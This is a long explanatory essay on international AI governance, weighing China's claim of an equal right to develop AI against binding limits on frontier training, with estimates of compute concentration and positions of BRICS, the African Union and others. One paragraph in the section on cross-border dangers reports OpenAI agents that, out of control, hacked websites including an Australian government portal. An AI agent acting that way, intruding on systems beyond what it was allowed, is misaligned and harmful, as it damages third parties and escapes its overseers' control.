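# Equal rights to develop AI and the international management of its risks

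## The dispute and the facts it starts from

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on how to develop artificial intelligence, share its benefits and contain its dangers. Since 2023 governments have held summits, issued declarations and set up new bodies at the United Nations. They have not settled whether anyone outside a country may decide what AI that country can build.

The dispute is between two claims. The first is that every state may develop and use AI on the same footing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made this claim in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". The second is that some AI is so dangerous to people everywhere that states need a common limit, meaning a rule that binds every party and forbids certain kinds of development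 or sets conditions on them.

A government can support both equal rights to develop AI and international management of its risks as long as these goals stay general, but they conflict once a rule applies to a particular state. The Chinese Initiative also calls for testing and assessment based on level of risk. In July 2026 the chair of a conference in Shanghai called for global emergency response mechanisms and, in the next point, for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

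Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, FLOP for short) without a licence, and sets up an inspectorate. A middle-income country has legally bought 20,000 H100s, AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and its national laboratory is using them to train a model for the country's hospitals and schools. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, the 20,000 chips together perform roughly 7 × 10²³ operations a day and will cross the limit on the 145th day. On the 100th day, the inspectorate tells the government to stop the training.

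The government can answer that its chips make up about a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, and that foreign companies trained larger models before the treaty existed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at the equivalent of 20 million H100s in May 2026. The inspectors can answer that a model of this size might help someone build a weapon, and that the victims could live anywhere. If the government ratified the treaty, the order rests on its consent, and the dispute is about whether the order is fair. The inspectorate has no authority over a government that never joined, though any danger from the model remains. No treaty in force today gives an international body this power over AI.

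### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. Developers train these systems by running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People who draft limits on AI favor this measure because they can estimate it before the model exists, from the number of chips, their speed and the days they run. However, it measures danger only indirectly, since a developer with better methods can reach the same ability with less calculation.

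Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and let customers use the models over the internet, where the company can refuse a user or a whole country. Others publish the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a state without its own frontier developer to get AI that no foreign company can switch off. They also complicate efforts to set a common limit, because a limit on training does not affect a model that is already on thousands of computers.

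Sovereign equality is the rule in the United Nations Charter that states are legally equal, however unequal their power. Each member, from Monaco to India, has one vote in the General Assembly. The rule does not entitle states to an equal share of anything. But in September 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included a right to develop AI under sovereign equality, along with an equal part in decisions and benefits. Accepting that states are equal in law leaves open whether each is entitled to a particular technology, or whether anyone is obliged to supply it.

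The force of a government's claim also depends on the kind of document that contains it. A declaration, such as the Initiative of 2023, states the political intent of one or more governments and creates no legal duty by itself. A General Assembly resolution carries more weight because the whole membership can vote on it. The Assembly can also use a resolution to create UN bodies, as it did in August 2025 with a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments and other participants. But a resolution on what states do at home is normally only a recommendation. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. An inspectorate with the power to halt a training run would in practice need a treaty.

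### Dangers that cross borders

The case for any common rule begins with the harm that one country's AI can do in another. The most familiar kind is misuse, in which a person uses AI, for example, to break into the networks that run a power grid or to get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system is not pursuing a course of its own, but it fails and harms people abroad who depend on it.

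National borders do little to contain such a system. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks online with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) describes this as a case of agents out of control and adds that other laboratories later reported similar cases. Australian criminal law covers intrusion into Australian computers, but it applies after the event, and no treaty gave Australia a right to inspect OpenAI's safeguards beforehand.

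The incident is only partial evidence for common limits. It shows that a company's agents can reach a foreign state's systems without any government having decided that they should. It does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, and it provides no evidence about biological weapons. It also does not show that a cap on training compute would have prevented the incident, since better isolation of the agents might have prevented it instead.

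### Who holds the computing power

Whatever rights states have, they start from very unequal positions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the American share of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries together have about 18 per cent. The gap is widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same estimates, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but these were less powerful.

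Epoch AI works from customs records and production data, and smugglers misreport their shipments to customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI separately estimated that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that measures chips by their speed relative to an H100). The middle value, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

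A count of known clusters, large groups of chips that work together, gave a similar result in May 2025. Epoch AI reported that about three-quarters of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The count's main omission is clusters that nobody has publicly described. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used these data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the count, cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. This limitation applies to every count by country.

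How much computing power China can use is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of Chinese models, but says the figure is very unlikely to be accurate much beyond the order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the figure at 4.6 million for 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language account of its study. About a million of these are chips in other countries that Chinese users reach over the internet. The two estimates are 14 and 23 per cent of Epoch's world total for May 2026. Some of the difference may reflect growth between the two counts, but at 1.8 million H100-equivalents it is ninety times the size of the cluster in the invented case, which should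 worry anyone who plans to enforce a limit by counting chips.

Countries other than the two leaders have far less computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The best-known count of host countries, by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford, found that only 32 countries host data centres for advanced AI, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports from the same study that more than 150 countries have virtually no such computing power, and that American companies run 87 AI hubs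 around the world. Other accounts, such as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, give 33 countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that 24 of these have chips suited to training advanced models rather than only running them.

The Oxford figures are from 2025 at the latest, and building has continued since. They also count a country as a host whether it has one modest site or dozens. A host may control little of what is built on its territory. For example, the Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls, which restrict the sale of technology abroad, and aimed them partly at Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in third countries, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported. US rules can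 therefore determine who uses a data centre in a third country.

### Where the frontier developers are

The companies that train frontier models are based in even fewer places than the chips. According to figures that the analyst Dror Poleg updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. He uses Epoch's list of notable models, so his figures don't cover everything that states and companies do with AI. Such estimates are also getting harder to make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that companies now produce over 90 per cent of notable models, and that the developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

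Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. But the United States does not control the whole supply chain. According to Stanford HAI, almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan. Stanford HAI also reports that this computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose stock of chips does not grow loses roughly 70 per cent of its share within a year.

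The United States' large lead over China in chips has so far produced a much smaller lead in AI ability. According to the study that ServerNews describes, the United States has about sixteen times China's computing power for training, but the leading Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind the American ones. (The sixteenfold figure cannot refer to all AI chips, because sixteen times 4.6 million is far more than the world has.) The think tank attributes the short lag partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. China rejects the American accusation that Chinese companies do this aggressively and in bad faith.

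The 6.5-month figure measures the lag between two countries, not between open-weight and closed models. It is still a fair first guess at the open-weight lag because several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' parameters. Where a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, Chinese open-weight models will lag by longer than the national figure, though a strong open-weight model from another country would shorten the worldwide lag. If the guess is about right, a country with no frontier developer can download a model roughly as capable as the best of half a year earlier, provided it has the chips to run it and companies keep publishing their parameters.

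### Four positions

The Chinese government holds that every country has an equal right to develop AI and take part in governing it, and it opposes technological monopolies and the barriers that other states put up. Many developing countries and middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States and China) want computing power, skills and a say in making the rules. Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that a few states and their companies now dominate all three. The United States government refuses outside control. President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", although he granted, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, that the technology has "some bad elements". Advocates of common limits want one binding rule for the most dangerous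 AI and checks inside every state that could build it, because a danger that one government allows can reach people in every other country.

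## China's case for an equal right to develop AI

Chinese officials have claimed an equal right to AI since 2023, in policy documents, a UN resolution, speeches, a white paper and a position paper. Changes in their wording have altered what other governments would have to accept.

### How the claim grew

China first made the argument about digital technology in general. In its submission on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, it asked states to respect each country's choice of digital path and to stop misusing security concerns to hold back the legitimate technological development of others. China applied these ideas to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Along with calling for equal rights, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological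 monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry asked for equal rights, opportunities and rules in the governance of AI as well as in its development, so China's claim included writing the rules from the start.

China then took part of this programme to the General Assembly, proposing a resolution on helping poorer states build up their AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), emphasises that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, while respecting intellectual property. It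 does not mention equal rights, and it leaves out military AI. The sentence on equal opportunities is in the preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that ask for action. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as non-binding and largely symbolic, and noted that the United States co-sponsored it.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued in July, has no sentence on equal rights. It calls on governments to respect national sovereignty and lists practical work such as building data centres, sharing data, setting up joint laboratories and removing barriers to technology. It also calls for "non-sensitive technology resources" to flow openly, which implies that some resources are sensitive, but it does not say who would decide which. The omission of equal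 rights was hardly a retreat, since Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that all countries and companies should have equal rights to use AI, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. In November, China (2025) submitted the Initiative again, to a UN commission on science and technology.

Between those two dates, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu connected the claim to the UN Charter by presenting it as part of sovereign equality. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) said that all countries "have the right to AI development", whatever their size, strength or wealth. He mentioned wealth where the Initiative had mentioned social system, so he was addressing poor countries more than communist ones. He also dropped the word "equal" from the right itself. This matters because a ban on building a certain system, if it applied to every state, would leave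 their rights equal but deny all of them the right to build it.

In June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper on global governance as a whole. Its one sentence of principle about AI asks states to guard "the red line of security and ethics" and to proceed in a spirit of openness, shared outcomes and equal rights. The white paper added a theory of why equality matters for rules, arguing that the results will be widely recognised by other states and have a solid legal basis only if all countries take part equally.

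A month later President Xi Jinping opened the conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four observations. He asked states to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" and to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". None of the observations contains the phrase "equal rights", although the chair's statement from the same conference does. The white paper had described the control of world affairs by a small number of countries in words similar to Xi's, just after a passage on the end of the colonial empires. In that light, Xi was warning that AI could repeat the industrial age, when some countries acquired the machines and others became their markets.

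The last text in the series came within a week, when China submitted a position paper to the Global Mechanism, a UN forum on digital technology and international security. Fudan University's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) describes the Global Mechanism as the UN's first permanent forum for dialogue of its kind. Tao and Sun (2026) summarise the paper in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They report that it says countries may choose their own path in AI and whose AI technologies, products and services they use, and that nobody should force them to take sides. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this principle "digital sovereignty" in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, had defined the term earlier in July at the first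 meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue. He said it meant that countries could choose AI products independently, without coercion, Zhang Jiahao reported for the news service ECNS.

### What it asks of other governments

Officials usually present all this as one principle, but it contains five separate claims, and a government could accept some and reject the rest.

| Part of the claim | Main texts | What other governments would have to do |
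|---|---|---|
| Freedom to develop AI | 2023 Initiative; Ma | Leave the country's own laboratories alone |
| Freedom to choose suppliers | 2026 position paper | Stop pressing the country to reject a rival's products |
| No obstruction | 2023 Initiative; Xi | Narrow or lift export controls, and open closed groups |
| An equal share in decisions | 2023 Initiative; Ma; white paper | Give up some influence over the rules |
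| Help for those behind | Resolution 78/311; 2025 Action Plan | Provide money, training or technology |

Help for countries that are behind in AI has been the easiest to agree on, partly because no one has to give anything specific. In resolution 78/311, the General Assembly encouraged technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can decline. The United States was able to co-sponsor the resolution while keeping its export controls. In Shanghai, Xi mostly offered training places and shared applications.

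The freedom to choose suppliers protects a customer against pressure to drop a Chinese supplier for an American one, or the reverse, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. On 12 June 2026 the US administration moved to block people living outside the United States from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, write that the company then suspended access to them everywhere. Any hospital in Brazil or Germany that relied on these models lost them, even though it had been free to choose them.

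An obligation of that kind could only come from the claim against obstruction, and that claim sets one state's sovereignty against another's. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) connects Xi's words to the American-led restrictions that have kept some of the world's most advanced technologies from China. Washington can reply that deciding what leaves its territory is as sovereign an act as deciding what to build there. Chinese officials do not deny that security can justify a restriction, but they object to "overstretching" security, a word that appears in the white paper and in statements by Ma and Xi. Xiao (2026), vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise grants in *China's vision for global AI governance* that every country has legitimate security concerns before criticising export controls on advanced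 chips.

But none of them gives a test for telling a legitimate restriction from an overstretched one. The test might be based on the restriction's purpose, the evidence of danger behind it, or how many harmless uses it blocks. Without a test, each government decides whether its own restrictions are legitimate, which is what China complains about.

### Rules written by the leaders

China's argument does not depend on bad faith in Washington, because a rule written only for safety can still protect the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Suppose governments agree in December that from January nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that finished a larger model in November can keep it, sell access to it, and use it to write better software and design better chips. A laboratory in a country that was still buying its first chips in November can do none of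 this and has to rent access from the company.

Chinese scholars describe the same problem in broader terms. Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in Chinese about a "deficit" in global digital governance. They attribute it partly to missing institutions and outdated ideas, and partly to the conduct of powerful states, which they call digital hegemonism, protectionism and imperialism. A report from a centre at Fudan University treats the gap in AI between countries as a new form of structural inequality. Xiao, who attended the UN's meetings in Geneva in July 2026, reports that the UN's Scientific Panel found the divide to be less and less about who has access to AI and increasingly about who can shape its future. On that view, a country could have cheap access to every foreign model and still be disadvantaged because it has little influence over how AI develops.

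The white paper's argument about authority does not depend on its other claims, and it should carry weight with people who want strict limits. A rule against dangerous AI has to work in countries that have not built any yet. A government that had no part in drafting the rule may not join it, and computing power could then move to that country. Giving many states a say may therefore be necessary for safety as well as fair.

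Both arguments concern who writes a rule and whom it favours, and neither shows that AI needs no rules. The laboratory's complaint would be much weaker if the rule also required the company to retire its larger model or share what the model can do. Broad participation also takes time. The white paper itself says that multilateral agendas are often "discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented". If a dangerous system arrives before nearly 200 governments agree, a rule made by a few of them may be the only one in force, and China's texts contain no answer for that case.

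### What China says about risk

These texts also call for safeguards. In its 2023 Initiative, the foreign ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also proposed "tiered and category-based management", which means sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and what they are for, and applying stricter requirements to the more dangerous ones. The ministry gave no examples, but under such a scheme a program that recommends films might need no approval, while one that controls a power grid might need tests before release and a person able to switch it off.

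The Action Plan of 2025 called for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, the exchange of information about threats, and preparations for emergencies. It also suggested platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. In Shanghai, Xi added technological monitoring and early warning to these proposals. An action plan on AI ethics from the same conference, drawn up under the guidance of China's industry ministry, called for more cooperation on managing risk. It also asked countries to develop approaches that suit their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*.

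The most concrete proposal is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (July 2026). The paper opens with the warning that AI has made cyberattacks easier and exposed critical infrastructure to high risk. China therefore proposed a global standard and testing system for the cybersecurity risk of large AI models. Models from Hangzhou and San Francisco would be graded on the same scale. This would be new, and it would bind the leaders in AI as much as anyone else. But the standard would be narrow, because a model graded as a low cybersecurity risk might still help someone make a biological weapon.

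Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. A national committee on cybersecurity standards had issued the first version in 2024. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that the new version updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures and other governance measures. Guo described these measures as recommendations, and they come from Chinese authorities, so they do not determine what other states may build.

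### The reply to calls for a slowdown

Guo mentioned the framework on 15 September, when a journalist asked about recent calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development and about how China assessed the risks. Guo said that the speed of AI made it more important to adjust regulation and strengthen safeguards promptly, "to prevent it from getting out of control". Guo added that China put equal emphasis on development and security, that it supported the UN as the main channel for governance, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own.

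In Xinhua's account, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. With the remark about single companies, Guo dismissed the idea that a few American laboratories could decide the pace for everybody, but named no speed, threshold or condition under which Chinese developers would pause. This answer had a practical advantage for China, whose best models were still behind the American ones. Chinese companies could catch up if only American companies slowed down, but would stay behind if both slowed equally. By making no commitment, Guo left open a slowdown by American companies alone without agreeing to an equal one, though nothing in the reply shows that this was the reason.

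### Whether a risk level could stop a state

China's support for sorting AI by risk level leaves room in principle for a ban, because the top level could be AI that nobody may build. The phrase "equal rights" also leaves room for one, since a rule that forbade the same system to the United States, China and Chad would treat all three alike. Ma's plain "right to AI development" fits a ban less well, but even that could mean a right to develop AI in general rather than every kind of it.

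The texts come close to a prohibition in two places. Xi and the foreign ministry both say that AI must always remain under human control. Taken literally, this forbids any system that people cannot control, and a developer who expected to lose control would have to stop. The "red line of security and ethics" in the white paper also sounds like a limit that no one may cross. But a limit needs a definition of where it lies and what happens to a state that crosses it. The Initiative, the Action Plan and the white paper provide neither, and neither did Ma. Nothing in those texts or in resolution 78/311 says that an international body could stop a state from building an AI system. The position paper, as Tao and Sun summarise it, would grade models but attach no consequence to a bad grade.

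China's preferred way for states to make decisions is a larger obstacle. The Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach, and full respect for differences between national policies. Consensus normally means that a decision passes only if no participant objects. The middle-income country with 20,000 chips could then block the order to stop its own training run. A ban could still work if every state agreed to it in advance and let inspectors apply it later without a new vote. China has neither proposed nor ruled out that arrangement for AI.

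Grading a finished model also happens too late to stop the laboratory from having or copying it. The grade can still be used to delay the model's release or restrict who uses it, which may be enough for most dangers. Preventing a state from having the model at all would require testing unfinished versions during training or limiting training compute beforehand. The Chinese proposals cover testing at length but include neither measure.

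China accepts stricter limits in other fields. According to the State Council Information Office, it "resolutely upholds" the international regimes on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. The main non-proliferation treaty bans nearly all its members from having nuclear weapons but lets five, including China, keep theirs. A government that supports this arrangement cannot consistently claim that sovereign equality rules out all bans, or even all unequal ones. To oppose similar limits on AI, it would have to argue that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons, or too useful to restrict in the same way.

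The *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, by experts from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and fourteen other institutions, goes a little further towards common management than China's official texts do. It recommends joint assessment of the risks of AI research, a UN body to coordinate major questions of AI security, international agreements made with universal participation, and emergency contacts between the major powers. But it puts respect for national sovereignty first among its principles, and this includes each country's right to choose its own plan for governing AI. That leaves open what would happen if a joint assessment found a country's plan too weak.

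### Objections, and how Chinese officials and scholars reply

People often worry that arguments from sovereignty protect governments from their own citizens as well as from foreign powers. China's earlier doctrine of cyber sovereignty gives grounds for this worry. In a Chinese-language paper for a UN working group on information security, China claimed that a state has supreme authority over the networks, users, online conduct, data and information within its territory, and the right to choose its model of governance without outside interference. A government could cite those claims to keep foreign inspectors out of a laboratory, but also to censor a chatbot or search its users' messages. The Initiative requires companies that sell AI abroad to obey the laws of the country they sell to, and those laws may include censorship.

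China replies in the same paper that all states extend their sovereignty to cyberspace in practice. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Global Times that the most important feature of the Chinese approach to digital sovereignty was the balance between security and development. Officials can also point to protections for individuals in China's own proposals. The Initiative calls for personal privacy and an end to discrimination by algorithms, and resolution 78/311, which China drafted, asks for full respect for human rights. Every government does regulate its networks, but the objection is about what a citizen can do when the state misuses its power, and the reply covers only what states may do in relation to one another. Each government would also decide for itself how to strike the balance that Zhang describes.

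In its paper on cyber sovereignty, China also wrote that a state may exercise "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over online conduct outside its borders if the conduct has a real and sufficient connection to that state. The state may then ask other countries for help. On this reading, a government whose power grid was attacked by a foreign company's AI agents would have a claim to jurisdiction over the company's conduct. The white paper condemns the abuse of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the reach of other countries' laws into foreign territory. The two positions are compatible only if there is a way to decide which connections are sufficient.

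Another objection is that China is itself a powerful state, one of the two leaders in AI and far ahead of the states it speaks for. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes the Shanghai speech as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. China Policy, in *PRC releases white paper on global governance*, interprets the white paper as part of Beijing's effort to gain more influence over international rules. China also has a veto as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which is in tension with a demand that all states decide on an equal footing.

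Chinese officials answer that China is itself a developing country and speaks as one. They cite the support China has received, including from the co-sponsors of resolution 78/311 and the 29 founding signatories of the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On the Security Council, the white paper supports more representation for developing countries and priority for Africa's demands, but it does not offer to give up the veto. Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, told Global Times that China has the only digital system truly independent of the American one.

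Wang's remark partly supports the critics, because a country that switches from the American system to the Chinese one is still dependent on its supplier. However, a small country is better off with two competing suppliers than with one, and Beijing cannot take back the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published. China gains from the claim, but that does not refute it, because if a rule protects the companies that are already ahead, it does so no matter which government points it out.

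China's own doctrine makes it harder for China to accuse the United States of "overstretching" national security than its officials admit. Its holistic concept of national security reaches well beyond military threats, and Cai and Li carried out their study under a state research grant on digital sovereignty from the perspective of that concept. Both governments define security broadly when they judge their own needs. This does not justify American export controls, but China would be more persuasive if it proposed a definition it was ready to apply to itself.

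Xiao defends China's emphasis differently, arguing that it matches what most countries need. For many of them, Xiao writes, AI in health care, farming or disaster prevention is often "more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". That may well be right, but Xiao is a scholar in Beijing describing other countries' priorities, and what those countries have themselves asked for is better evidence.

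## What developing countries and middle powers ask for

African governments' stated priorities for AI partly support Xiao. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which African ministers adopted in Accra, lists farming, health, education and public services among its priorities. But it also asks the Union's Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", and it plans an annual conference on AI safety and security. The ministers evidently saw no need to choose between development and addressing catastrophic risk. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance, so it is better evidence of what these governments want than of what they will do.

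The nearest match to China's position came in July 2025 from the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They declared that all countries, at any stage of development, "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". The consultancy Trivium China noted the resemblance in *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025). But China had to agree to the text, so the resemblance is weak evidence of what the other members would have written alone.

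The BRICS leaders left out China's complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and kept only a general wish to avoid barriers in AI supply chains. They added demands that are less prominent in China's texts: fair payment for people whose work AI developers use, protection for workers, and technical standards that do not shut out small companies and developing economies. China objects mainly to governments that withhold technology, but Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the summit, also objected to the people who own it. He said that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

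India is even harder to place in China's camp. It belongs to BRICS, but in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, at the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi. The summit's declaration refers to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Asking for help to develop AI is a softer demand than claiming a right that others must not obstruct. The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

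These governments mostly ask for a seat in the bodies that make international rules, access to computing power and models, and freedom to set their own domestic rules. A system of common limits could meet much of each demand.

### A seat where rules are made

African governments have little presence in global discussions of AI, and the African Union gives practical reasons for this. Most meetings take place in rich countries, in cities that are expensive to travel to. Officials often don't hear about the relevant events, and few have the technical training to follow the harder discussions. African experts are often at the centre of these meetings, but the Union counts this as brain drain, presumably because they work for institutions outside Africa.

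Attendance was much broader in New Delhi, at the first global AI summit in a developing country. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration (many headlines counted all 88 as countries), and at least thirty participating countries had not yet signed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations. The General Assembly resolution of 2024 had more than 140 co-sponsors.

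These totals do not separate poor countries from rich ones, and they measure support for a finished text rather than participation in writing it. Okolo and Raji point out that the frameworks now gaining influence, including the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, took shape without most of the countries they call the Global Majority. Many developing countries have taken part when the text was non-binding, but few have when the rules had more effect.

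A treaty on dangerous AI could give every party a seat and a vote. Its secretariat could also remove some of the African Union's obstacles cheaply by paying for flights, holding meetings in Nairobi and training diplomats. It would be harder to settle how the parties make decisions, because BRICS leaders want "consensus-based processes", as China does. Common limits could work with equal votes, but they would fail if any state could veto each decision to enforce them.

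### Computing power and models

The African Union wants African governments and companies to be the main investors in computing power, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", but it calls the private sector's present contribution insignificant. It therefore recommends that countries share computing platforms. The BRICS leaders ask for access to "critical components", money from development banks, and open models that need few resources. In New Delhi, governments agreed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. The largest sums went to the host, India, whose technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

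A limit on the largest training runs would not affect most of this. A national cluster of 1,000 H100s, a twentieth the size of the one in the invented case and with its chips running at the same rate, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A government that wants a model for a local language, or to run one that somebody else trained, would never come near the limit. That could change if better methods made smaller runs dangerous and the parties lowered the limit.

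The conflict is over open models. The BRICS leaders encourage open-source development, but a serious limit would probably have to stop developers from publishing the most capable models, and poorer states would then lose their cheapest way to get them. A limit with licences could also lead to what the BRICS leaders fear most from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work): a few actors controlling it and everyone else depending on them.

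### Freedom to set domestic rules

BRICS leaders also say all countries have the right "to establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions". African governments are starting to use that right. Okolo and Raji count about 13 that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. In Nigeria, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024, and a bill in Kenya would require licences for robotics and AI.

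The European Union, as well as the United States, puts outside pressure on these rules. Companies that sell in Europe often apply European rules everywhere, and other governments copy those rules. Okolo and Raji cite critics who say European rules may not fit countries with different social norms and less capacity to enforce them. The African Union has separate risk categories for environmental harm, such as data centres that threaten water supplies, and for harm to African values and indigenous knowledge.

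A common limit on frontier training would barely affect any of this. It would set a minimum, and each government could add its own rules on water, privacy, languages or hospital software. A party could no longer allow its own laboratories to exceed the limit or keep inspectors out of them. The BRICS leaders wrote that global governance must "operate under national regulatory frameworks". This is compatible with a common limit if it means that each state passes the agreed limit into its own law. If it means that national law prevails over the limit, the limit would not be binding.

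The BRICS guidelines also cover only non-military AI. A treaty on frontier training with the same exemption would have a large loophole, because a government could call a training run military and later use the model for anything.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the dependence that these texts describe became a practical problem for some of America's closest allies. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners who defend computer networks. On 12 June the US government sent the company an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign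 employees.

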